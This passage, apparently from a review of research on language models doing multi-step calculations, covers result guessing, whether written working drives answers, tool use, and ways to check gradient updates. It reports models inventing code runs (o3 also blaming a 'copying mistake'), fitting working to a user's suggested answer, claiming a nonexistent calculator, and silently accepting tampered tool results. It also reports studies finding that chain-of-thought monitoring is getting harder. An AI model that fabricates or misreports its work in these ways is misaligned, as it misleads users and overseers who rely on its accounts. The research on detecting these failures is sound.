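Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, set a harder task on larger grids, with 14, 30 or 118 connection points. The models had to choose each generator's output to minimize cost, and give the resulting voltages. Bernier and colleagues tested open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, without tools, on 1,000 problems per experiment. They checked whether the voltages and generator outputs stayed within their limits and whether the power flows balanced at each point.

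Almost every model satisfied 55% to 60% of the constraints, regardless of its size. These scores mostly reflect which constraints are easy. The models kept nearly all voltages and outputs within their limits, which any ordinary-looking value would satisfy. On the two smaller grids, before any extra training, they satisfied the power-flow equations at only 0.1% to 12% of the points. Those equations account for about 40% of the checks, so a model that met every limit and failed every equation would score about 60%.

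Bernier and colleagues call this "Result Guessing", meaning that a model recognises the type of problem and supplies values that look like a solution. They infer this from the errors, which grew when they removed a line from the grid, and present it as an interpretation. The two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models balanced more of the flows than their ordinary counterparts. One balanced 11.7%, compared with 0.2% for its ordinary version. Reinforcement learning that rewarded satisfied constraints raised the other from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-point grid but made it worse on the 14-point one. So the models may not have been guessing everything, though none came close to a usable answer.

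### The right method with a wrong total

Guo and Bereyhi (2026) tried to distinguish misunderstanding a problem from miscalculating its answer in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 30 random problems at each size. Both models could reason first but had to answer with only a list of numbers.

In the main task, the model divides a fixed amount of transmission power among K radio channels to send as much data as possible. The best solution works like pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The model has to find a common water level, and each channel then gets the level minus the height of its floor, or nothing if the floor is higher. The level is

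level = (total power + sum of the floors in use) / number of channels in use

An answer is valid if it has the right number of entries and stays within the power budget, even if it isn't the best answer. With one attempt, o4-mini gave a valid answer about half the time at 90 channels. Gemini did so more than half the time up to 170 channels and more than a third of the time up to 400. From 190 channels on, Gemini never found the best answer in a single attempt.

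One of o4-mini's wrong answers shows how a calculation can fail even though the method is right. The problem had 150 channels and a budget of 60, and the model's numbers added up to 60.45. In the first few entries, which the paper prints next to the correct ones, every nonzero value is too high by almost the same amount, about 0.0045. So the model evidently got the water level slightly wrong and then did the subtractions correctly. An error of 0.45 in adding up about a hundred floors could cause this.

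A gradient step also uses the same values in several calculations. The prediction error on one example enters the gradient for every weight, so a small mistake in one prediction can shift all the new parameters while the rest of the working looks correct.

On larger problems, o4-mini mostly failed by writing the wrong number of entries. At very large sizes, Gemini also broke the required format by adding text or using the wrong separators. A user who asks for several hundred updated weights could see the same length and formatting errors even if the model's arithmetic were perfect.

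The models did worse when the objective was data sent per unit of power, a less familiar problem. With only 40 channels, o4-mini found the best solution in about 3% of cases. In a third task, Gemini had to find the point closest to a given one among the points that satisfied an equation and two kinds of limits. When the equation had to hold to within 0.001, Gemini produced a valid answer in 93% of cases with 30 variables but 13% with 60, even with five attempts. Most of its valid answers were also the best possible, so the main difficulty was precision.

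Feedback helped a lot. With up to five attempts at the main task, o4-mini stayed above 50% valid answers up to 130 channels, and Gemini was above 90% at 200 channels. But the feedback came from a program that checked each answer and reported, for example, the exact total power used, so the models didn't have to find their own mistakes.

### Simulating a network from its weights

To calculate a neural network's gradient, a model first needs the network's prediction. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to work out the output of tiny one-layer transformers from their weights. They fed the weights in as vectors rather than as digits in the prompt, so the experiment tests whether a language model can learn to combine the operations that produce the output, but not whether it can do written arithmetic.

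The model's accuracy on a single matrix-vector product stayed at chance for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to 92%. But accuracy stalled at 45% when the model had to compute a whole feed-forward block (two matrix products with a nonlinear function in between) in one forward pass.

The model reached that 45% by relying on the block's input, and did almost none of the intended calculation. Because the block adds its result to its input, a classifier that used only the input and ignored the block's weights scored 45.1%. When Kabra and colleagues split the work into five forward passes, one for each matrix, and used ordinary code for the nonlinear functions and rescaling, accuracy on new networks rose to 99%.

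Working in separate steps clearly helped, as the theory of fixed-depth networks would suggest, but the code calculated the tanh-like functions that models have difficulty with. To write out a gradient step, a model would have to calculate those functions itself and then do the backward pass.

### The results side by side

| Test | Task | Written working | Tools | Result | Meaning for a gradient step |
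|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Tsai | Ten gradient-descent updates | Yes | None reported | Final loss near the reference | Doesn't show that the updates were correct |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Matrix products up to 5×5 | Yes | None | Near perfect | A small linear step with simple numbers is probably feasible |
| Zheng and colleagues | Least squares | Required | None | 0% for GPT-4 | A correct layout can contain guessed numbers |
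| Kodathala and Vunnam | Equations that need iteration | No | None | Mean relative error 0.77 to 1.26 | Little, since the models had to guess |
| Kodathala and Vunnam | The same equations | Equation and starting guess only | Newton solver | Mean relative error 0.23 to 0.30 | Setting up the problem can also fail |
| Chen and colleagues | Gauss-Seidel on a small grid | Yes | None | At best 54% within 5% | Repeated updates are unreliable even with few variables |
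| Bernier and colleagues | Cheapest operation of a grid | Reasoning models only | None | 0.1% to 12% of power flows balanced | Plausible values may not satisfy the equations |
| Guo and Bereyhi | Dividing power among channels | Hidden reasoning | None on first attempt | Half valid at 90 channels (o4-mini) | One wrong shared value can spoil a long list |
| Kabra and colleagues | Forward pass of a tiny network | None | Code for nonlinear parts | 45% in one pass, 99% in five | Each operation needs its own step |

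### How to test a gradient step directly

A direct test would be simple to build. The prompt would give the formula of the model being trained, its parameters, the data and the learning rate. It would also have to specify everything else that affects the answer, including whether the loss is a sum or an average, whether it has a factor of one half, how many digits to keep, and that all gradients use the old weights. Random numbers would prevent the language model from recalling a textbook example.

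The grading matters more than the prompt. If the learning rate is small, a model that returns the old parameters unchanged looks nearly right. In the straight-line example, a learning rate of 0.001 changes w from 1 to 1.008, so an answer of 1 is within 1% of the correct value. The grader should therefore compare the model's change in each parameter with the correct change, which here means comparing 0 with 0.008. It should also check the predictions, errors and gradients separately, each against the model's own earlier numbers, so that an early mistake isn't counted again in later steps.

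Some problems should use a learning rate so high that the correct step increases the loss. In the same example, a rate of 0.4 gives w = 4.2 and b = 2, and the loss rises from 6.5 to 19.7. A score based on the final loss would rank a model that guessed a better-fitting line above one that calculated the step correctly.

Researchers could then increase the arithmetic in each step by going from 1 weight and 2 examples to 10 weights and 20 examples, and increase the number of steps from two to five or ten. A small network with tanh would add the chain rule and a nonlinear function. At each size, researchers should test the same problems with an immediate answer, with free written reasoning and with a code interpreter. Running open-weight models on their own computers would let them rule out hidden tools.

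Researchers could find out where errors begin by supplying the correct predictions in some prompts and the correct gradient in others. Rahmani used this method to show that a model was losing track of its position in a program rather than misapplying the rules.

The test would also need many problems. A model would have to do about 300 steps without an error for us to be 95% confident that it gets at least 99% of steps right. Repeating the same problem would show whether the model makes the same mistake each time, in which case voting across its answers would help less.

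If accuracy fell faster with size than independent multiplication errors would explain, the cause would probably be something else, such as mistakes in the long sums or picking the wrong number from the data.

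## Whether the written working is what produced the answer

Checking every line of a written gradient step can show that the numbers are right, but not that the model used those lines to get its answer. The model may have computed the answer within its layers, guessed it correctly, or written steps to fit an answer it already had.

With the earlier rule x → 3x + 5 mod 17 and a starting value of 2, the correct values are 11, 4, 0, 5 and 3. The table shows four replies a model without tools might give.

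| Reply | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| 11, 4, 0, 5, 3 | The model computed each value from the one before |
| 11, 5, 0, 5, 3 | The answer is right, but 0 doesn't follow from 5, so the model got it some other way |
| 11, 4, 9, 14, 8 | The model guessed the last three values, which are in the right range but don't follow the rule |
| "I ran this in Python and it printed 3" | The model invented the run |

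Guesses can be hard to spot. If a model writes tanh(0.7115) = 0.61, the value is correct to two decimal places, but the text doesn't show whether the model calculated it or guessed.

Written working that comes after an answer can't have produced it, because each forward pass takes only the earlier text as input. With a reasoning model, the neat steps in the reply may be a write-up of a much longer chain of thought that the user never sees.

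### An addition and the explanation of it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a replacement for parts of the network out of "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt. To test the map, they suppressed or swapped features in the original model and observed how its output changed.

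Researchers found that a model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process. The example shows that a model's description of its method is poor evidence of the method. We can learn little from it about written working, because the model answered before it explained anything. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", later passes could have used that line.

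The same model could also use intermediate results it never wrote. On the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3", features for the sum 9 were active and fed into the multiplication, although the model wrote only 27.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Three other prompts did involve written steps. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the map showed it finding the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the map showed no sign of a calculation, though Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out that their method had missed one.

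In the third prompt, the user asked the model to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and the map showed that it got this by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote working that led to those instead, but on the square root it found the correct value whatever they suggested.

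With the angle in radians, the cosine is 0.755, so the product should be 3.78. A reader who checked only that 5 × 0.8 = 4 would find no error. Users who include their own result when asking a model to check a gradient step run the same risk.

These cases show that such things happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

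### Claims to have run code

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, studied an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers talked to the model themselves, then had another language model hold many more conversations with it and searched the transcripts for false claims. Although they gave o3 no code tool, it often claimed to have run Python code, in some cases on a laptop of its own.

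In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number and wrote that it had tested it with a program, though it had not run one. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake.

Transluce suggested several possible causes. One is that the software removes a reasoning model's chain of thought after each reply, so if the user then asks how the model got a number, the model has to reconstruct an account from the reply alone. Rewarding only correct final answers in training may also teach a model to sound certain about work it hasn't done.

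The problem did not end with o3, since models in the more recent linear algebra tests also invented software output.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. This could help detect invented tool use, but the report is still text generated by the same model, and Claude's account of how it adds numbers suggests that a model may not be able to describe every shortcut it takes.

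The only good evidence that code ran is the surrounding software's record of tool calls. A correct result doesn't prove that code ran, because the model could have worked it out or recalled it.

### Why long calculations need written steps

Long recurrences give the best reason to believe that models use their written steps to reach the answer. When a calculation has no shortcut and doesn't fit in a forward pass, the model has to rely on the text to complete it. In the running-total experiments, written working raised the best result from at most six words to more than 2,000, so something in that text must have helped.

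That conclusion applies to the text as a whole, not to each line. A model that can do two steps at once could compute the third value in the table directly from the first, so an error in the second value would not affect the third. This would explain a reply like 11, 5, 0, 5, 3. The answer may also have come from the hidden chain of thought rather than the steps in the reply.

A higher score with written working doesn't prove that the model used the content of the steps, since irrelevant filler text also helps some models. But the gains from filler are far too small to explain a jump from six words to 2,000.

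### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

If a model uses its written steps to calculate the answer, changing a step should change the answer in a predictable way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to write out the steps of long multiplication and of a grid problem, in which it had to find the path with the largest total while moving only right or down. The grid problem is a recurrence because the best total at each square is that square's number plus the larger of the best totals above it and to its left.

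The researchers replaced one number in the working with a random one and let the model continue. In one multiplication they changed a carried 2 to a 4, and the model wrote 8,493 × 7 = 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the changed carry required. The final answers also often changed as predicted, more reliably on the grids than on the multiplications.

The most common exceptions were shortcuts. When the model multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, for example, changing a carry altered the next digit in its working but not the product, apparently because the model just copied 7,967. Zhu and colleagues also trained models on working that contained only numbers and symbols. These did about as well as models that wrote full explanations, so the calculation seems to have depended on the numbers, with the words around them adding little.

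General models depend less on their written steps when a problem is easy for them. When Jia and Mu gave Gemma-2-9B changed steps, this caused far more wrong answers on multi-step arithmetic than on word problems, where the model usually carried on without mentioning the change. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with about 12% wrong answers on the word problems and 78% on the arithmetic. The size of the change hardly mattered, as adding 1 to a number caused almost as many wrong answers as doubling it and adding 3.

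A drawback of editing the text is that the model then reads working it would not have written. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) reports experiments that changed the network's internal activity instead. Each problem is a chain of two to six lookups among facts about invented words, such as "The r of X is Y", and the model writes the result of each lookup. The state is the current word, so this too is a recurrence.

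For each step, the researchers made a second prompt with one fact changed so that the step gave a different word. They recorded the network's activity where the model wrote that word, then inserted that activity at the same step of the original run, leaving the original word in the text. If the model relied on its written step, the final answer should switch to a specific word the researchers knew in advance.

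| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | Answer switched to the predicted word |
|---|---|
| Internal activity at the written step | 76.9% |
| The same activity inserted at a random place | 11.3% |
| Internal activity at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% |

So this model used most of its written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their steps, by 20 percentage points on the shortest chains and 7 on the longest. But their method may understate this reliance, since the lower layers still have access to the original word.

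In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, answers switched in 68% of cases with two lookups but only 30% with six. If longer calculations depend more on written steps, the figure should have risen. Perhaps the model found the answers by some means other than the written steps, or perhaps the inserted activity worked less well in a weaker network. The test used only problems the model had answered correctly in the required format, fewer than half of the total.

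Some written steps seem to be padding. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) took a class of steps that had seemed unnecessary in an earlier test and replaced each with a step from a different problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when neighbouring or random steps were replaced. The exception was a logic test whose steps depend closely on one another, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points. The steps of a recurrence depend on one another at least as closely.

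Where the experimenter changes the working also matters. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of thought mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer, such as "the answer is 12", even if the earlier steps point elsewhere. An experimenter who edits that statement therefore learns little about the steps. This is less of a concern when the model has to continue from the middle of a calculation, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

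None of these experiments can distinguish a calculated value from a guessed one. If a model guesses that a cosine is 0.8 and then multiplies the written value by 5, changing 0.8 to 0.6 would still change the answer from 4 to 3. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test shows whether the steps affect the answer, but not whether they reflect the computation inside the network.

### Newer models need the writing less

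The Qwen, Gemma and Llama models in these experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, and much larger models can calculate more before they write anything. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The argument from necessity applies only to calculations that a model can't do without writing, and there are fewer of these as models improve.

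Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that this ability improves when pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also improve it.

Researchers can find the length at which a particular model needs written working by giving it the same recurrence at increasing lengths and allowing no working. Once its accuracy falls to the level of guessing, the written working must have contributed to any correct answer it gives with working. The best models now do better than guessing on a five-step recurrence modulo 17 without working, but they would almost certainly be reduced to guessing on a thousand steps of Rule 110.

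### What checking each line can establish

If a written recurrence starts from the right state, copies every input correctly, and applies the rule correctly in every line, its last value is correct, however the model produced it. Someone who needs only that value doesn't have to know what happened inside the network.

Predicting how a model will do next time requires knowing whether its written working produced the answer. A model might use the 16-step cycle of x → 3x + 5 mod 17 to find the thousandth value, then fill in correct lines for the steps in between. Those lines would pass every check, but they would be little help in predicting whether the model could handle a rule with no short cycle.

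A failed check shows only that the written argument is broken; the answer may still be right, as in 11, 5, 0, 5, 3.

Checking that the lines agree can miss errors in values that come from outside the working, such as a cosine, a tanh or a number copied from the prompt. The invented 0.8 is consistent with everything after it, so the checker has to calculate the cosine independently. Similarly, a miscopied target in a gradient step goes unnoticed unless the checker compares it with the data. If the model writes only every tenth state, the checker also has to redo the nine missing steps.

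Checking a random sample of lines is much more likely to catch invented working than a single slip. If a fifth of the lines in a long calculation don't follow from the line before, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. But if a model makes one mistake in 1,000 lines and continues correctly from the wrong value, only one line fails the check. A sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including that line, even though every later value could be wrong.

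## When to rely on a model's calculation in technical work

A technical calculation usually involves choosing a method, deriving the formulas, running the calculation and reporting the result. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) includes an example from SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. In it, a laser holds a microscopic bead in place while water molecules knock it about, and the task is to find how far the bead typically moves.

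| Job | In the bead problem | Possible mistake | Effect of a limit on execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method | Simulate the motion in small time steps | Time steps that are too long | Indirect, when the choice depends on a number |
| Deriving the formula | Write the rule for the next position and velocity | Wrong sign on the laser's pull | Indirect, when testing the rule on numbers |
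| Running the calculation | Apply the rule thousands of times | One wrong digit at step 412 | Direct |
| Reporting the result | Give the average squared distance and its unit | Copying the wrong figure | Small, since copying is also a step |

A model can be good at calculation and bad at planning, or the reverse. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sorted a fine-tuned model's wrong answers on Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four than with three. A calculator would have removed only the calculation errors.

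A model can calculate the correct result and still report a wrong answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) uses the category "Tool Ignored" for a similar mistake, in which the code returns the right result but the model's answer is wrong.

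### The calculator argument

Many engineers would say that unaided calculation hardly matters because their assistants can run code, just as physicists can use calculators. A short Python program finishes a thousand simple steps before a model has written out one. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that, for work that needs high reliability, the model should write code and an interpreter should run it.

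In one experiment, training made a model much better at predicting program output without running the code, but no better at repairing software. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites this experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter version of the Code World Model was trained on records of running Python programs. Its score at predicting the output of short functions rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

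Machine-checked proofs support the same position on a larger scale. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, and that a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the main results depend. If one in 10,000 of those had been wrong and nobody had checked them, the proof would have contained about 150 errors. Because the checkers reject wrong steps, it doesn't matter how many Claude tried while finding the proof.

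### The reply

People who disagree mostly accept that long calculations should be done in code, but they argue that a model still needs to work through steps by reasoning alone to use code well.

Reviewing a program means working out what it will do, often without the data or hardware needed to run it. Planning a training run means predicting roughly how it will go before paying for it. When a wrong unit or misplaced bracket makes an interpreter return an absurd number, the model needs a rough estimate of the right answer to detect the error. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes tool use as relocating the remaining requirements rather than eliminating them. The interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the program still has to express the right calculation.

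### What the evidence says about each position

The Riemann hypothesis proof shows that unreliable steps need not prevent a major result, but it could be checked against a formal statement, which most technical work lacks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that had to hold: the formal statement is correct, the files compile, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Programs established the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts who had carefully examined the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library. Without a formal statement of what a simulation should compute, an interpreter can confirm only that the program runs.

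Some of the failed programs for the bead problem in *From Execution to Capability* computed the bead's new velocity but never stored it, so the next step started from the old one. These programs still ran without an error message and printed a number.

The same bug could easily occur in training code. Suppose a program for the straight-line example calculates `new_w = w - rate * gradient`, does the same for b, and never copies the new values back into w and b. The correct values of w after the first three steps are 1.8, 2.05 and 2.127, but the faulty program gives 1.8 every time because it keeps repeating the first step. A test of only the first step would pass. Someone who worked out the second step by hand, or noticed that the value had stopped changing, would find the bug.

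*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested how well models can follow a program with tools disabled, using 400 cases, mostly from programming contests. The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted the final output correctly for 93% of the shorter runs and 77% of the longer ones. When it had to give the values of several variables partway through the longer run, it was right 65.5% of the time. With minimal reasoning, the same model was right about 8% of the time on that task.

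A reviewer needs those intermediate values to find a state-update bug, so a model that gets them wrong a third of the time is a useful but fallible reviewer. However, the tasks were demanding, and one had a loop that runs 1,002 times. A reviewer can often trigger the same bug with a smaller input, and in those cases the 93% score on shorter runs is more relevant.

The SWE-bench result is also inconclusive. The model was small and solved fewer than a fifth of the problems, so other weaknesses may have hidden any benefit.

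Predicting a training run also takes less calculation than it seems to, because the useful questions are whether training will converge and roughly how fast, not what the parameters will be after 10,000 steps. For a simple model, both can be answered with a short calculation. In the straight-line example, the loss's largest and smallest curvatures add up to 7, which is the sum of x² + 1 over the data points, multiplied by 2/n. Neither curvature can be more than 7, so any learning rate below 2/7, or about 0.29, is safe. A rate of 0.1 will converge and a rate of 0.4 probably won't.

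The exact curvatures are 6.85 and 0.146. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by about 1.5% per step and takes 47 steps to halve, so stopping after 20 steps would leave most of it. In a neural network, the curvature changes during training, which makes such estimates much rougher.

### Noticing an absurd result

A model that can calculate the right answer may still accept a wrong one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a code interpreter, then secretly altered the interpreter's results. They multiplied or divided each result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

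In the interpreter test, the models gave the altered result as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without any tool. For the smaller alterations, where the factor was between about 2 and 101, they accepted 24.5% of the wrong results, with rates ranging from 5% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60% for GPT-5.4 nano. The test didn't include the largest commercial models, so these averages may not apply to them.

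Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models accepted an altered result. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for one model and 96% for the other, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, but the models rarely warned the user.

On average, six models accepted an altered output 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool, but 1.8% of the time when the same output appeared as information from the user. So the models could usually detect the error, but relied too heavily on the tool. This weakens the argument that better mental arithmetic would make models notice absurd results, since these models could mostly do the arithmetic already. Instructing the models to verify conflicting results lowered acceptance only to 30.4%.

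### Right once and right every time

Someone who uses a calculation repeatedly needs it to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this consistency. It has 544 simple questions, in groups of four similar ones, which the models answered without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The chance of getting a whole group right, with four tries at each of its four questions, averaged 85.8%.

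If each try had failed independently 3% of the time, all 16 would have been right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the failures concentrate on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking such a question again would give another wrong answer, so a repeated answer is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

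The 86% figure is too low for written calculation. Errors in reading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and in the mathematical and algorithmic groups, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98.3% of the questions correctly on all 16 tries. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so ordinary questions of the same kind are probably easier. But these are short tasks that most people can do in a minute or two, and a long calculation has far more steps that can go wrong.

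The reasoning setting can matter more than the choice of model. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the mathematical and algorithmic groups fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Users of commercial assistants don't always know which setting they are using.

### Do models know when they need a tool?

If models recognised the calculations they can't do reliably, users could let them decide when to rely on their own calculation. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Some of the tasks required following a procedure, from a single print statement to a 20-step algorithm.

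By default, the models used tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have done without tools. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls, but the models also skipped many calls they needed. For one Qwen model, accuracy fell about two and a half times as much per skipped call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to think first about whether it needed a tool cut its accuracy from 83% to 48%, because it often wrote that it would call one and then never made a valid call.

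Sun and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity just before it answered. Given one task that the model could do alone and one that it couldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They conclude that models already know when they need tools but don't act on it. That may be too strong, since the classifier learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of task and could have picked up signs of difficulty that the model never uses. The classifier still worked when they compared only tasks of the same difficulty level.

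In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate three questions about a tool call: whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve the answer, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, and found that the models often misjudged the first two. On word problems with large numbers, where calculator calls were free, Gemma 3 27B used the calculator 94% of the time and scored 56%. When a classifier decided which problems to use the calculator on, the model used it 29% of the time and scored 59%.

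That is a small gain, and unnecessary calls to a free calculator do little harm. On plain multiplication, they rarely lowered the score. The word problems were different because the model had to decide what to enter and what to do with the result. For long calculations, it is therefore safer to ask for code explicitly than to let the model decide whether to use it. A general instruction to use tools sparingly is likely to backfire.

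### Checking a calculated update

The simplest way to check a gradient step is to run it in code and compare the result with the model's. The user should confirm from the software's log that the program ran, since models sometimes make up the output of code that never ran. If the same model wrote the program, the code and the model's own calculation may contain the same mistake, such as a missing factor of 2, so it helps to test the program first on a case with a known answer.

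A second check needs only the loss function. It is the one applied earlier to w1 in the two-weight network, and for any parameter w and a small change h it estimates the gradient as

(L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

where L is the loss with all the other parameters unchanged. The gradients to compare with are −0.4230 for w1 and −0.2486 for w2. The table adds a larger h for w1 and a check of w2.

| Parameter | h | Loss at w + h | Loss at w − h | Estimated gradient |
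|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.01 | 0.14048 | 0.14894 | −0.423 |
| w1 | 0.1 | 0.10716 | 0.19223 | −0.425 |
| w2 | 0.01 | 0.14218 | 0.14716 | −0.249 |

In code, where numbers have about 16 digits, a very small h such as 0.00001 works well. A model calculating in text should use a larger h. If it rounds the losses to three decimal places, h = 0.01 gives (0.140 − 0.149)/0.02 = −0.45. This is about halfway between the correct gradient and −0.476, the result of using the new w2 by mistake, so the estimate doesn't show which is right. With h = 0.1 and the same rounding, the estimate is −0.425, which is much closer to the correct gradient.

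Checking every gradient entry separately takes two loss calculations per parameter, or 118 for a network with 59 parameters. Changing all the parameters at once takes only two. For example, raising both weights by 0.01 gives a loss of 0.13800, and lowering both by 0.01 gives 0.15143. The difference divided by 0.02 is −0.6715, close to the sum of the two gradients, −0.6716. Errors in two entries could cancel in this sum, so a program should change each parameter by a different random amount and multiply each gradient by its parameter's change before adding them.

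These checks compare the gradient with the loss function, so they miss any mistake in the loss function. If a model has copied a target of 5 as 6, the gradient will be wrong but will still match the loss. The checks also don't test the last stage of the update. Subtracting the new parameter from the old one and dividing by the learning rate tests that stage, since the result should equal the gradient. For w1 this is (0.5 − 0.7115)/0.5 = −0.423. If the model had added the gradient instead of subtracting it, the result would be +0.423.

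A third option is to have a model repeat the whole calculation in a new conversation that doesn't contain the first answer, because a model may adjust its working to fit a result it has seen. As with voting, repetition helps only if the attempts don't make the same mistakes, and using a different model doesn't guarantee that. On *Humanity's First Exam*, different models tended to fail on the same question within a group, though many of those questions involved pictures.

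For a recurrence or a series of updates, the model should write out the full state at every step, so that a program or a person can check each step separately and restart from the last correct one. The state has to include everything the next step uses, which for the bead means the position, the velocity and the random numbers that represent the knocks from water molecules. If only the positions were listed, the missing velocity update would be much harder to spot.

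### Deciding whether to rely on the result

The decision depends on four things: the number of operations, the error rate, what happens to an error afterwards, and the cost of checking compared with the cost of a mistake. With N operations and an error rate of e for each, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − e)^N

The error rate should come from testing the same model, with the same settings, on the same kind of calculation, because published rates differ by a factor of hundreds. The table shows two possible rates.

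| Calculation | Operations | Chance of a mistake if e = 0.1% | Chance of a mistake if e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step estimate | 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| One update of a line, two data points | 14 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| One update with 10 weights, 20 examples | About 810 | 56% | 8% |
| 1,000-step simulation, 10 operations per step | 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

Accuracy on long calculations often falls faster than this formula predicts, so the figures for the simulation are probably optimistic.

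If errors fade, some mistakes won't matter and the result may still be good enough. If they grow, even rounding can ruin it. A check is worth doing when it costs less than

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the check would find × cost of a mistake

Suppose someone wants to know the cost of processing 12 million records at 0.04 seconds each, with a 20% margin, on eight machines that together cost $24 an hour. The work takes 480,000 seconds in total, which is 60,000 seconds, or 16.7 hours, when split across the machines. The margin raises that to 20 hours, which costs $480. Even at the higher error rate, the chance of a mistake is only 0.5%. If a wrong estimate would waste $480, the expected loss is $2.40, so it makes sense to rely on the answer after a quick check that its size is plausible. If the same estimate were part of a million-dollar contract, the expected loss would be $5,000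 and a proper check would be worth the time.

The choice between the model and code is closer for one update of a straight line with two data points. Suppose a programmer uses the result to test training code, and a wrong value would make them spend an hour looking for a bug that doesn't exist. With a 1.4% chance of a mistake, the expected loss is a little under a minute, about as long as running the update in code takes. With 10 weights and 20 examples, the expected loss at the higher error rate is over half an hour, so the programmer should use code. Later training steps might shrink an error in the parameters, but the programmer needs this particular update to be correct.

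Nobody should rely on a model to work through the 1,000-step simulation in text. In the bead problem, the laser keeps pulling the bead back, so the effect of one wrong position would soon fade, but a wrong rule would affect every step. In a chaotic system, a single wrong digit could change all the later results. Writing out the steps would also take tens of thousands of tokens, while running the program takes very little compute.

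The model or the user should check the program instead. They can work out the first two or three steps by hand and compare the full state with the program's, then halve the time step and see whether the answer changes much.
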